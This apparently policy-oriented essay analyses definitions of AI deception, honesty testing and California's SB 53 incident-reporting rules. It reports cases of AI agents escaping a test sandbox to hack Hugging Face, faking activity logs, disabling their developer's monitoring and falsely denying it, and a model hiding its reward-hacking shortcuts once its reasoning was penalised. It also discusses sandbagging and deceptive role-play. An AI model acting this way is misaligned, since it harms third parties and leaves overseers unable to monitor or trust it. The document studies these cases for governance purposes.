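*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The test is whether a system shows a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and that its training can explain. The system does not need to have beliefs or goals.

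Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* and tried to make honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England was convinced, told Germany it was ready to attack. CICERO had arranged the betrayal before it made the promise, so a change of plans cannot explain what it did.

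People with different theories of AI can use this definition. Park and colleagues argue that some philosophers would say CICERO has a goal because that best explains its behaviour. Others think that language models only play roles, but a model can still play a deceptive one. Even a critic who thinks that models string words together without understanding them can distinguish outputs that lead people to true beliefs from those that lead them to false ones. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement incompletely theorised.

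But "some outcome other than the truth" can include imitation, which Park and colleagues count as a form of deception. By their definition, a model trained to copy human writing deceives when it regularly repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. This definition may be reasonable for listing risks, but it is too broad for a law that punishes deception.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues keep belief and intention but define both by behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the conditions:

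- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false.
- An agent *intends* to cause an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it does. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to do something else.
- One agent *deceives* another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it.

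They illustrate this with a war game. An army has a 90% chance of being strong, and only its commander knows whether it is. The commander gets two points for not being attacked, plus one point for defending if the army is strong or retreating if it is weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. Since most armies are strong, the enemy's best policy is to attack only those that retreat.

Suppose the army is weak. If the commander retreats, the enemy attacks and the commander scores one point. If the commander defends, the enemy stays away and the commander scores two, so the commander defends. The enemy acts as it would if it had seen a strong army, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. It therefore falsely believes the army is strong. To check for intention, suppose the enemy was never going to attack. Retreating would then score three points and defending only two, so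 the commander would retreat. The commander's reason for defending is therefore to prevent the attack.

The last condition holds because the commander would defend whether the army was strong or weak, so defending does not show a belief that it is strong. It does not show a belief that the army is weak either, although the commander can see that it is. The definition still applies because it requires only that the deceiver *lacks* the false belief. Some philosophers have proposed the same change to the traditional definition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her.

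A computer can check these conditions. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that examined every possible situation in two small games and stopped an agent from learning any deceptive strategy, while still letting it learn the best honest one. But a language model can receive almost any text, so listing every situation is impossible. Testing for intention also requires knowing what the system would have done if its actions had led to different consequences. For a model that has finished training, this may mean training another version and comparing the two.

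The third definition comes from the study of animal signals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, describe a signaler that sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaler, the action is reasonable given the receiver's belief, and that belief differs from the signaler's own.

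Chen and colleagues say this definition avoids attributing intention to the model, but their last condition still refers to what the signaler believes. The definition also allows the receiver's belief to be true. If an agent's records indicate that its code is broken, and it reports that the code works, the report can be deceptive even if the code happens to work. Under the traditional definition, this would be a failed attempt to deceive.

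A false signal counts as strategic deception rather than error if it becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. A tester can check all three conditions by experiment.

### An error, some flattery and a false report

Three cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a camera shop's chatbot tells a customer that a lens fits her camera, because the shop's catalogue contains a mistake. In the second, a chatbot praises a user's hopeless business plan, because its developer trained it on ratings from users, who like praise. In the third, a coding agent reports that its program passed all the tests, although the agent never ran them.

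| Definition | Honest error | Flattery | False report of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | Only if the chatbot disbelieves its praise and means to mislead | Yes, if the agent has beliefs and intentions |
| FTC test | Probably, and the shop is responsible | Depends on what users reasonably expect | Probably, if customers rely on such reports |
| EU ban | No | Only if it distorts a decision and significant harm is likely | Only if it distorts a decision and significant harm is likely |
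| Park and colleagues | No | Yes, if it is a pattern | Yes, if it is a pattern |
| Ward and colleagues | No | Yes, if the chatbot would be frank were approval guaranteed | Yes, if the agent would be truthful were acceptance guaranteed |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes, if praise recurs where it pays and differs from the chatbot's own assessment | Yes, even if the program happens to work |

Only the FTC test counts the honest error as deception. This suits the test's purpose, since the customer has a useless lens whatever the chatbot believed, and the shop is in the best position to correct the catalogue. A safety regulator has good reason to exclude the same case because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the remedy for error is better data and better-calibrated confidence, while deception calls for tests that try to provoke it.

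The flattery is the hardest case, because the chatbot may have no stable opinion of the plan to contradict. A tester can show it the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the verdict changes with the author, the praise does not depend on the quality of the plan. The chatbot may still be merely indifferent to the truth, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from deception when any benefit is a coincidence. Here the training rewarded approval, so the benefit is not a coincidence, and it is fair to call a persistent habit of flattery deceptive even if the chatbot believes nothing. The FTC's 2026 proposal might cover the flattery too, because pleasing the user is an undisclosed objective other than accuracy.

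An official can establish that the report is false without any theory of belief, by comparing it with the record of the commands the agent ran. One such comparison does not show whether the agent was careless, so the official needs many reports. A careless agent should sometimes forget to mention tests that it did run, so an agent whose mistakes nearly all make its work look better is responding to what is rewarded.

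### Testing for honesty

A chatbot that gives a wrong answer may be lying or may be mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, separates the two. The testers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it consistently takes to be true. They then pressure it to say something else, for example by making it the press assistant of a company accused of fraud. If its statement contradicts its earlier answer, the statement counts as a lie, whether or not the earlier answer was correct.

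Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was honest in more than half of the cases. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems. The finding about size still matters because it suggests that honesty does not automatically improve as models learn more.

The test uses a model's answer to a neutral question as a proxy for its belief, which is reasonable if the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. The use of assigned roles is easier to criticise, because a model that writes a misleading press statement on instruction might be deceiving the public or following its employer's orders, and the person who wrote the instruction shares the blame. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Chen and colleagues describe *sandbagging*, in which models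 deliberately perform badly in evaluations to hide what they can do.

A broader criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers did not want) with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" when it saw a swan. Film of another chimpanzee, Nim, was later analyzed and suggested that he was often responding to his trainers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research similarly relies too much on anecdotes, uses human mental terms too freely, and often lacks control conditions and a clear theory. They do not conclude that scheming is impossible.

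Park and colleagues illustrate deception with a famous anecdote in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, claimed to have a vision impairment and so got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. GPT-4 wrote the lie, but a researcher operated the web browser for it, and a single episode cannot show how often a model would do this unaided.

Park and colleagues had already answered the complaint about mental terms. Their definition needs none, and they wrote that debates over definitions "will provide little comfort" if AI spreads false beliefs across society. Their reply does not address the complaint about anecdotes, but later research can. Ape researchers had a few animals, each with its own history, whereas AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence in its instructions. They would use this method to check the signs of strategy that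 Chen and colleagues list. The critique therefore gives good reason to distrust some of the early evidence, but less reason to doubt that deception can be measured.

### When Google penalised the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some researchers treat this text as a proxy for what the model believes and intends. It seems to provide a direct record of a plan to mislead, which other tests lack. Chen and colleagues warn that nobody has established that the text reveals a genuine intention. A result Google published in October 2026 gives a more practical reason for caution.

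A model rewarded for completing tasks in training may learn to earn the reward through shortcuts instead of doing the work. A coding model might alter the tests so that a faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

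According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

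These figures imply a larger change than the percentages suggest. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, it would take 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth.

This was one small run outside any product, and the signs Google counted are proxies for shortcuts. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the start. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, and it is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

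Legislators have begun to address deception by AI models in law, and California includes it in its definition of a critical safety incident. If a statute treated a model as deceptive only when its written reasoning revealed a plan to mislead, developers would have a strong incentive to penalise such reasoning. They would then report fewer violations, but the remaining deception would be harder to find. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, because evidence of intent would become less reliable once it was used as the legal criterion. It could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since Google's penalty was an accident.

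Reasoning may also be a more reliable guide to some models than to others. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist, so a court that relied on the model's reasoning as evidence at the time could not have known how well the model could control it.

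Courts and regulators should still use a model's written reasoning when it is incriminating. A plainly worded plan to mislead a customer is strong evidence of intent, much as it would be in a defendant's diary. They should give little weight to the absence of such a plan, especially if the developer's training penalised the model for writing one down. A statute could require developers to disclose any such training, or could prohibit it, as some American states prohibited drivers from refusing a breath test.

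## California's definition of a critical AI safety incident and its first test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to notify the state of one kind of deception by their AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The amount of computing is a proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be.

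Under *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

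All developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, have to report a *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report needs only the date, a short, plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

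### Four kinds of incident

The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

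A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a human did it. Because the last test imagines a human doing the same thing, officials don't have to decide whether software can commit theft, but they still have to imagine the human's state of mind, since taking property by mistake is not theft.

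Officials can apply most of the first three clauses without much judgement, because they can find out whether anyone was hurt. The fourth is much closer to a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the act does not define "deceptive techniques" or set a baseline for judging whether catastrophic risk has increased.

### How the conditions got into the law

Newsom had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He said regulation had to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, and set up a group of experts to advise on a replacement. State senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, then drafted SB 53 with a focus on transparency.

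His first definition of an incident was much broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the July 2025 version of the bill, under which theft of a model's weights was reportable even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control counted if it injured someone or damaged property. Deception to subvert a developer's monitoring counted whenever it occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, even if no effect on catastrophic risk was shown.

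By September all three had become narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the changes, which included limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, were meant "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and several others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

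The committee gave no separate reason for adding the catastrophic-risk condition to the deception clause, which, unlike the others, still does not require any harm. The condition most likely came from the same effort to reduce the number of reportable events.

The amendments also left the definition at odds with its purpose. In the same analysis, the committee wrote that the reporting system was meant to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". A clause that applies only after somebody has died or been injured can do little to identify or mitigate harms that early.

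### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and confined them to an isolated environment. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

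California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office later added that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. The office did not say in either statement which condition the break-in failed to meet, so the reason has to be inferred from the statute.

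The first clause does not apply, because there is no report that anyone took the models' weights and nobody was physically hurt. The second does not apply because the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, although the break-in was the right kind of event, a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control. The third does not apply because nobody was injured. OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense of the phrase, and under the July 2025 wording the cost to Hugging Face would probably have been enough to make the incident reportable.

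The remaining clause concerns deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), two lawyers analyzed this clause soon after the break-in and found every element uncertain. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they might only have been using every available means to finish the task, and no public evidence at the time showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing.

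Stronger evidence appeared in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A false log misleads anyone using it to monitor the agent, so this fits the words "deceptive techniques" and "monitoring" well. But Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks earlier.

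The act's exclusion for tests applies only to its deception clause, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion should not apply, as Arnold and Llerena also argue. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

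Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, an increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. They point out that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than an event that kills 50 people. But one could reasonably argue that the condition was met, because autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control are among the dangers the act names, and here models had done both outside a laboratory for what seems to be the first time. The act does not supply the baseline needed to decide whether this increased the risk or only revealed it.

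The state therefore most likely decided that the harm, and the risk of greater harm, were too small. Snow's word "threshold" fits this explanation better than it fits the exclusion for tests. The state was right about the first three clauses. Its conclusion on the fourth is defensible but depends on facts about the agents' conduct and abilities that OpenAI knew far better than any official.

### The cases disclosed in October

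On 20 October OpenAI described two cases that test the deception clause more directly. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Without a death, an injury or an enormous financial loss, the first three clauses do not apply. The agent that did not lie seems to fall outside the fourth as well, because that clause requires *deceptive* techniques. The agent weakened the monitoring, but it was acting on a misread instruction, which is not deceptive. The developer may lose just as much oversight in this case as when the agent lies.

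The agent that lied is harder to classify, because the clause covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and this agent's denial came afterwards. The better reading is that the clause still applies, since a developer will not repair monitoring that it believes is working, and so a false denial prolongs the subversion. A strict reader would object that the lie only concealed the subversion. If OpenAI's benign explanation is correct, though, the agent may not have been trying to subvert anything, and a court would have to decide whether "to subvert" requires a purpose or only an effect. The EU's ban on manipulative AI raises the same difficulty with the word "purposefully".

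The exclusion for tests does not apply if the agents were doing ordinary work, as the reference to routine instructions suggests. The main obstacle is again the requirement of catastrophic risk. The drafters of this clause seem to have had in mind an agent that switches off its monitoring and lies about it, but a single false denial about a routine task does not clearly make a catastrophe more likely. On the public facts, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report in either case.

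### OpenAI, Wiener and the legislature

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents and better protect their systems during both training and evaluation. It would define such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

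Because this wording requires neither injury nor deception, it would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover the October cases, in which the agents interfered with OpenAI's own monitoring and no third party was involved. The word "could" might also extend the definition to ordinary tests, since a model that breaks into a simulated company has shown that it could break into a real one.

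Adding unreleased models to the law would not by itself have been enough to cover the July break-in. The act already requires a report to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so it plainly covers some incidents that happen before release. The conditions about harm and risk did more to exclude the break-in than the fact that one of the models was unreleased.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that there was more to do. By September he was arguing that the bill Newsom vetoed would have covered the break-in because it had several triggers. In early September he joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling for a safety pact among AI companies, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

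Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but only the legislature could widen its definition of a "critical safety incident". Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This requirement does not cover the incident definition. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, but the act gives it no power to widen California's own definition.

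Legislators have held at least two hearings. At the first, on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The committee held another on 27 October to review the act's results. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that legislators questioned AI executives and experts. Two weeks later, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), still listed among California's tasks ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

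Although California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still act on it. He opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in.

### Should the triggers be narrow?

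The practical argument for narrow triggers is that models often misbehave. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model told to update a web app produced a picture of a fake version instead. If developers had to report every such episode, the Office of Emergency Services might receive so many reports that it missed the serious ones. Developers that looked harder for misbehaviour would also have more to report.

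There was also a political argument for narrowing the definition, since a broad one would have no effect if the governor vetoed the bill. Legislators' votes do not seem to have been the main difficulty, as the Assembly committee had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by ten votes to none. But Governor Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to produce one that Newsom would sign. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed the July version, though the later amendments made his signature more likely.

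Arnold and Llerena reply that the threshold is far too high for a duty as light as reporting, because the government will already know once a model has killed someone or caused $1 billion of damage. They also object that the deception clause requires a developer to establish that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen before it has to report, although officials need the report to help them find out. They would make loss of control and deception each sufficient but not necessary for a report, and would keep today's narrow categories for more burdensome duties.

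The events of 2026 mostly support them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in voluntarily, but only after the victim had announced it. An earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German website in May, became public in September because Reuters reported it. OpenAI also set limits on the outside investigation in August. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Voluntary disclosure also puts the most forthcoming companies under the most scrutiny, while nobody can tell whether a silent company has had no incidents or has not disclosed them.

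Concern about trivial reports is a better reason to keep a condition on deception than to require an injury before theft of weights or loss of control counts as an incident. Those two events should be rare, and they matter even if nobody is hurt. Restoring the July 2025 wording for weights and dropping the harm condition for loss of control would close the most obvious gap with little downside. Large developers could report minor deception in the confidential summaries they already send the state every few months.

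A broader definition would still need careful drafting, because companies cannot easily comply with a reporting duty whose scope is in dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

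### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act would have led to the same result as SB 53. Arnold and Llerena report that New York, Illinois and California define a critical safety incident identically. As with the official definitions of AI, this agreement is weak evidence that the definition is right, because California's law inspired the other two.

European law defines harm more broadly. The AI Act's definition of a *serious incident* includes one that leads "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). It sets no minimum number of victims and no $1 billion threshold. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay"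 (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the act, sets deadlines for this. It explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, for which developers should send a first report within five days. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under EU law, though similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many terms in the EU's broader wording as vague or undefined.

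The table applies each definition to the July break-in and to the October agent that lied.

| Definition | July break-in | October false denial |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted, and the New York and Illinois laws | No, according to California, though the deception clause is arguable | Only if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 as drafted in July 2025 | Probably, as loss of control that damaged property | Probably, if the denial helped to subvert monitoring |
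| OpenAI's proposed wording | Yes | No, because no third party was involved |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, according to Herbosch and Bastians | Probably not, unless serious harm followed |

The European definition covers damage to outsiders better, but California's deception clause is the only provision now in force in either place that could require a report of a lie that has not yet hurt anyone. If California removed or lowered the catastrophic-risk condition, the state would learn of some oversight failures that a European regulator would learn of only after serious harm.

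## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the ten cases side by side. The fourth column names the people who suffer when a criterion gives the wrong answer.

| Concept | Criterion | Purpose | Who bears the errors | Who can revise it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Irreversible loss of all brain functions | End treatment, allow organ donation | Patients, families, people waiting for organs | State legislatures; doctors for the tests | The tests do not check every function the statute covers |
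| Moral status of the embryo | Primitive streak, or 14 days | Allow research within a limit most people accept | Embryos, if they deserve more protection; future patients | Parliament | Laboratories reached the limit, and embryo models have no first day |
| Capacity to decide | Four abilities, and an impairment that explains the loss | Protect people who cannot decide, leave others free | Patients | Parliament; courts, by interpretation | "Use or weigh" lets in the assessor's own values |
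| Deprivation of liberty | Continuous supervision and control, not free to leave (until 2026) | Independent checks on confinement | People in care | The UK Supreme Court | Far more cases than local authorities could assess |
| Intellectual disability | Low IQ, weak adaptive skills, early onset | Exempt people from execution | Prisoners | States, within limits the Supreme Court sets | Florida read an imprecise score as exact |
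| Intent | A mental state that jurors infer from conduct | Match blame to fault | Defendants and victims | Legislatures and courts | Outward tests punished carelessness as intent |
| Driving automation | The parts of driving a system is designed to perform | Give engineers a shared vocabulary | Drivers and other road users | SAE International | Regulators used a label that makers assign themselves |
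| AI system | Inferring how to generate outputs | Decide which software the law covers | People whom excluded software treats unfairly | EU legislators | Exclusions depend on how basic or familiar a program is |
| Deception | Likely effect on a reasonable consumer, or a pattern of causing false beliefs | Protect people who rely on what they are told | Consumers and the public | Regulators and legislatures | A penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts |
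| Critical safety incident | Four kinds of event, most of which require actual harm | Warn the state before a catastrophe | The public | California's legislature | The first serious break-in did not qualify |

In the medical and death-penalty cases, the people officials assess suffer most from a mistake, and they or their relatives can go to court. Jahi McMath's mother and Freddie Lee Hall both did, and their cases exposed faults that experts had tolerated for years.

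With AI, officials mostly classify a company's product. If they wrongly include it, the company notices at once and can pay for lawyers and lobbyists, whereas outsiders harmed by a wrongful exclusion may never learn that a rule could have protected them. Most pressure to revise these criteria will therefore come from people who find them too broad. OpenAI's request to widen California's definition is an exception, and it came only after a very public break-in.

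### How criteria fail

Drafters could have spotted several of these faults before any real case arose. The American statute on brain death covers functions that the accepted tests don't check. Florida ignored a margin of error that psychologists already knew about. California tied its testing permits to automation levels that manufacturers choose themselves. The state's conditions for reporting AI incidents excluded a cyberattack that injured nobody. A drafter who tries a definition on a dozen invented cases should catch most faults of this kind. But some gaps are deliberate. California's legislators narrowed their definition to reduce opposition.

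Other faults appear only with use. The 14-day limit did not restrict embryologists until they could keep embryos alive for that long. The acid test for deprivation of liberty increased applications about tenfold within a year. In a training run that Google described in October 2026, an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned, as Goodhart's law predicts. Careful drafting cannot prevent all such faults, so someone needs to be responsible for monitoring how a criterion performs and have the power to change it.

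Fixing one problem with a criterion can create another. The UK Supreme Court relieved overloaded assessors by narrowing the definition of detention, but staff may now miss residents who are unhappy but quiet. Courts that look beyond an IQ score avoid false precision, though their decisions depend more on which expert they believe.

### Rules, factors and which way to err

Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collects one hundred official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a basic calculator, and another third had no definition.

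Weitzel finds that numerical definitions give developers the clearest rule but are likely to become outdated. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Less than four months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that outperformed several leading ones at a reported training cost of about $5.5 million. A definition that weighs many factors is less likely to become outdated, but Weitzel warns that it may have the problems of every factor it includes.

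Since no definition will fit perfectly, Weitzel advises legislators to decide which mistakes they would rather make. A law on autonomous weapons should be broad, because the worst outcome is that a developer designs around it. A law on telemarketing can be narrow, because a few extra sales calls do little damage.

This advice works well for the older cases too. A mistaken execution cannot be undone, so courts should lean towards hearing further evidence from a prisoner. Reporting an AI incident to California is a small burden, so the state could have adopted a broader definition. Courts and legislators can also combine a number with individual judgement, as the majority in *Hall* did with IQ scores, but only if someone has measured how far the number can be wrong.

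### One criterion or several

Most of the ten criteria worked best for their original purpose, and problems often began when someone used one for a different purpose. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, compared influential legal definitions of AI and found that drafters often copy them whole into laws with quite different goals. The drafters may leave out the companion terms, such as "high-risk system", that limited the original definition.

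Separate criteria cause problems, most clearly in the case of death. Inheritance, marriage and the law of homicide all depend on whether someone has died, and Jahi McMath's family had to deal with two states that disagreed about whether she was dead. A status that affects a person's whole legal position needs one criterion, but a law that only attaches a duty to an event can have its own. For example, the same software can reasonably count as an electronic agent in American contract law and fall outside the EU's definition of AI.

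Legislators can sometimes do without a definition of AI. Discrimination, unsafe products and fraud are older than the technology, so a law can prohibit them whatever tool somebody uses. Aspen Digital cites the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 American bill that covers automated systems according to the decisions they affect. Its definition needed no update when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, whereas the OECD revised its definition of AI to cover such systems. The bill never became law, though, so no company has had a reason to look for gaps in it.

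### Review and expiry dates

A review date obliges somebody to look at a criterion again. An expiry date goes further, because the criterion lapses unless legislators renew it.

An expiry date would have been dangerous for the legal criteria for brain death. The attempt to revise the American statute failed in 2023, and hospitals could carry on only because the old text stayed in force. Had it expired, they would have had no statutory definition of death while 41 organisations argued over a new one. A lapse matters much less for a reporting duty, which legislators could restore a few months later with little harm done. Expiry dates therefore suit criteria that people do not rely on from day to day.

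Reviews are safer but easy to ignore. California's yearly review covers the definition of a frontier model but not the definition of an incident, the one that failed. Dates can also change. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the longer delay was needed because technical standards and inspection bodies were not ready.

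### A presumption at work: the EU's computing threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Officials cannot check this before a model exists, so the act *presumes* that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications.

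In the AI Act, systemic risk is the concept, high-impact capability is the criterion, and the count of operations is the test. Each step from concept to test can introduce error. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the act defines systemic risk separately from high-impact capabilities, and argues that a model should have to meet both definitions.

The presumption works as follows:

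1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. This can happen before training ends.
2. The developer may contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. It carries the burden of proof, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025).
3. The Commission may add a model that is below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

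It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer, because it knows its own model far better than any official does. The US Supreme Court rejected a presumption of intent in *Sandstrom* because a defendant could go to prison based on it, whereas a developer that fails to rebut the presumption in AI law has to do more testing and paperwork.

The number is less exact than it looks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to calculate it. One uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. The results usually agree to within a factor of two. Outsiders have less information. Epoch AI, a research group, listed 33 models above the threshold, the latest from about mid-2025, and could not rule out 22 more. It puts the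 French model Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, but this is a rough estimate based on training cost, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Regulators should allow a margin of error for the same reason that courts do with IQ scores.

#### Does greater efficiency make the number obsolete?

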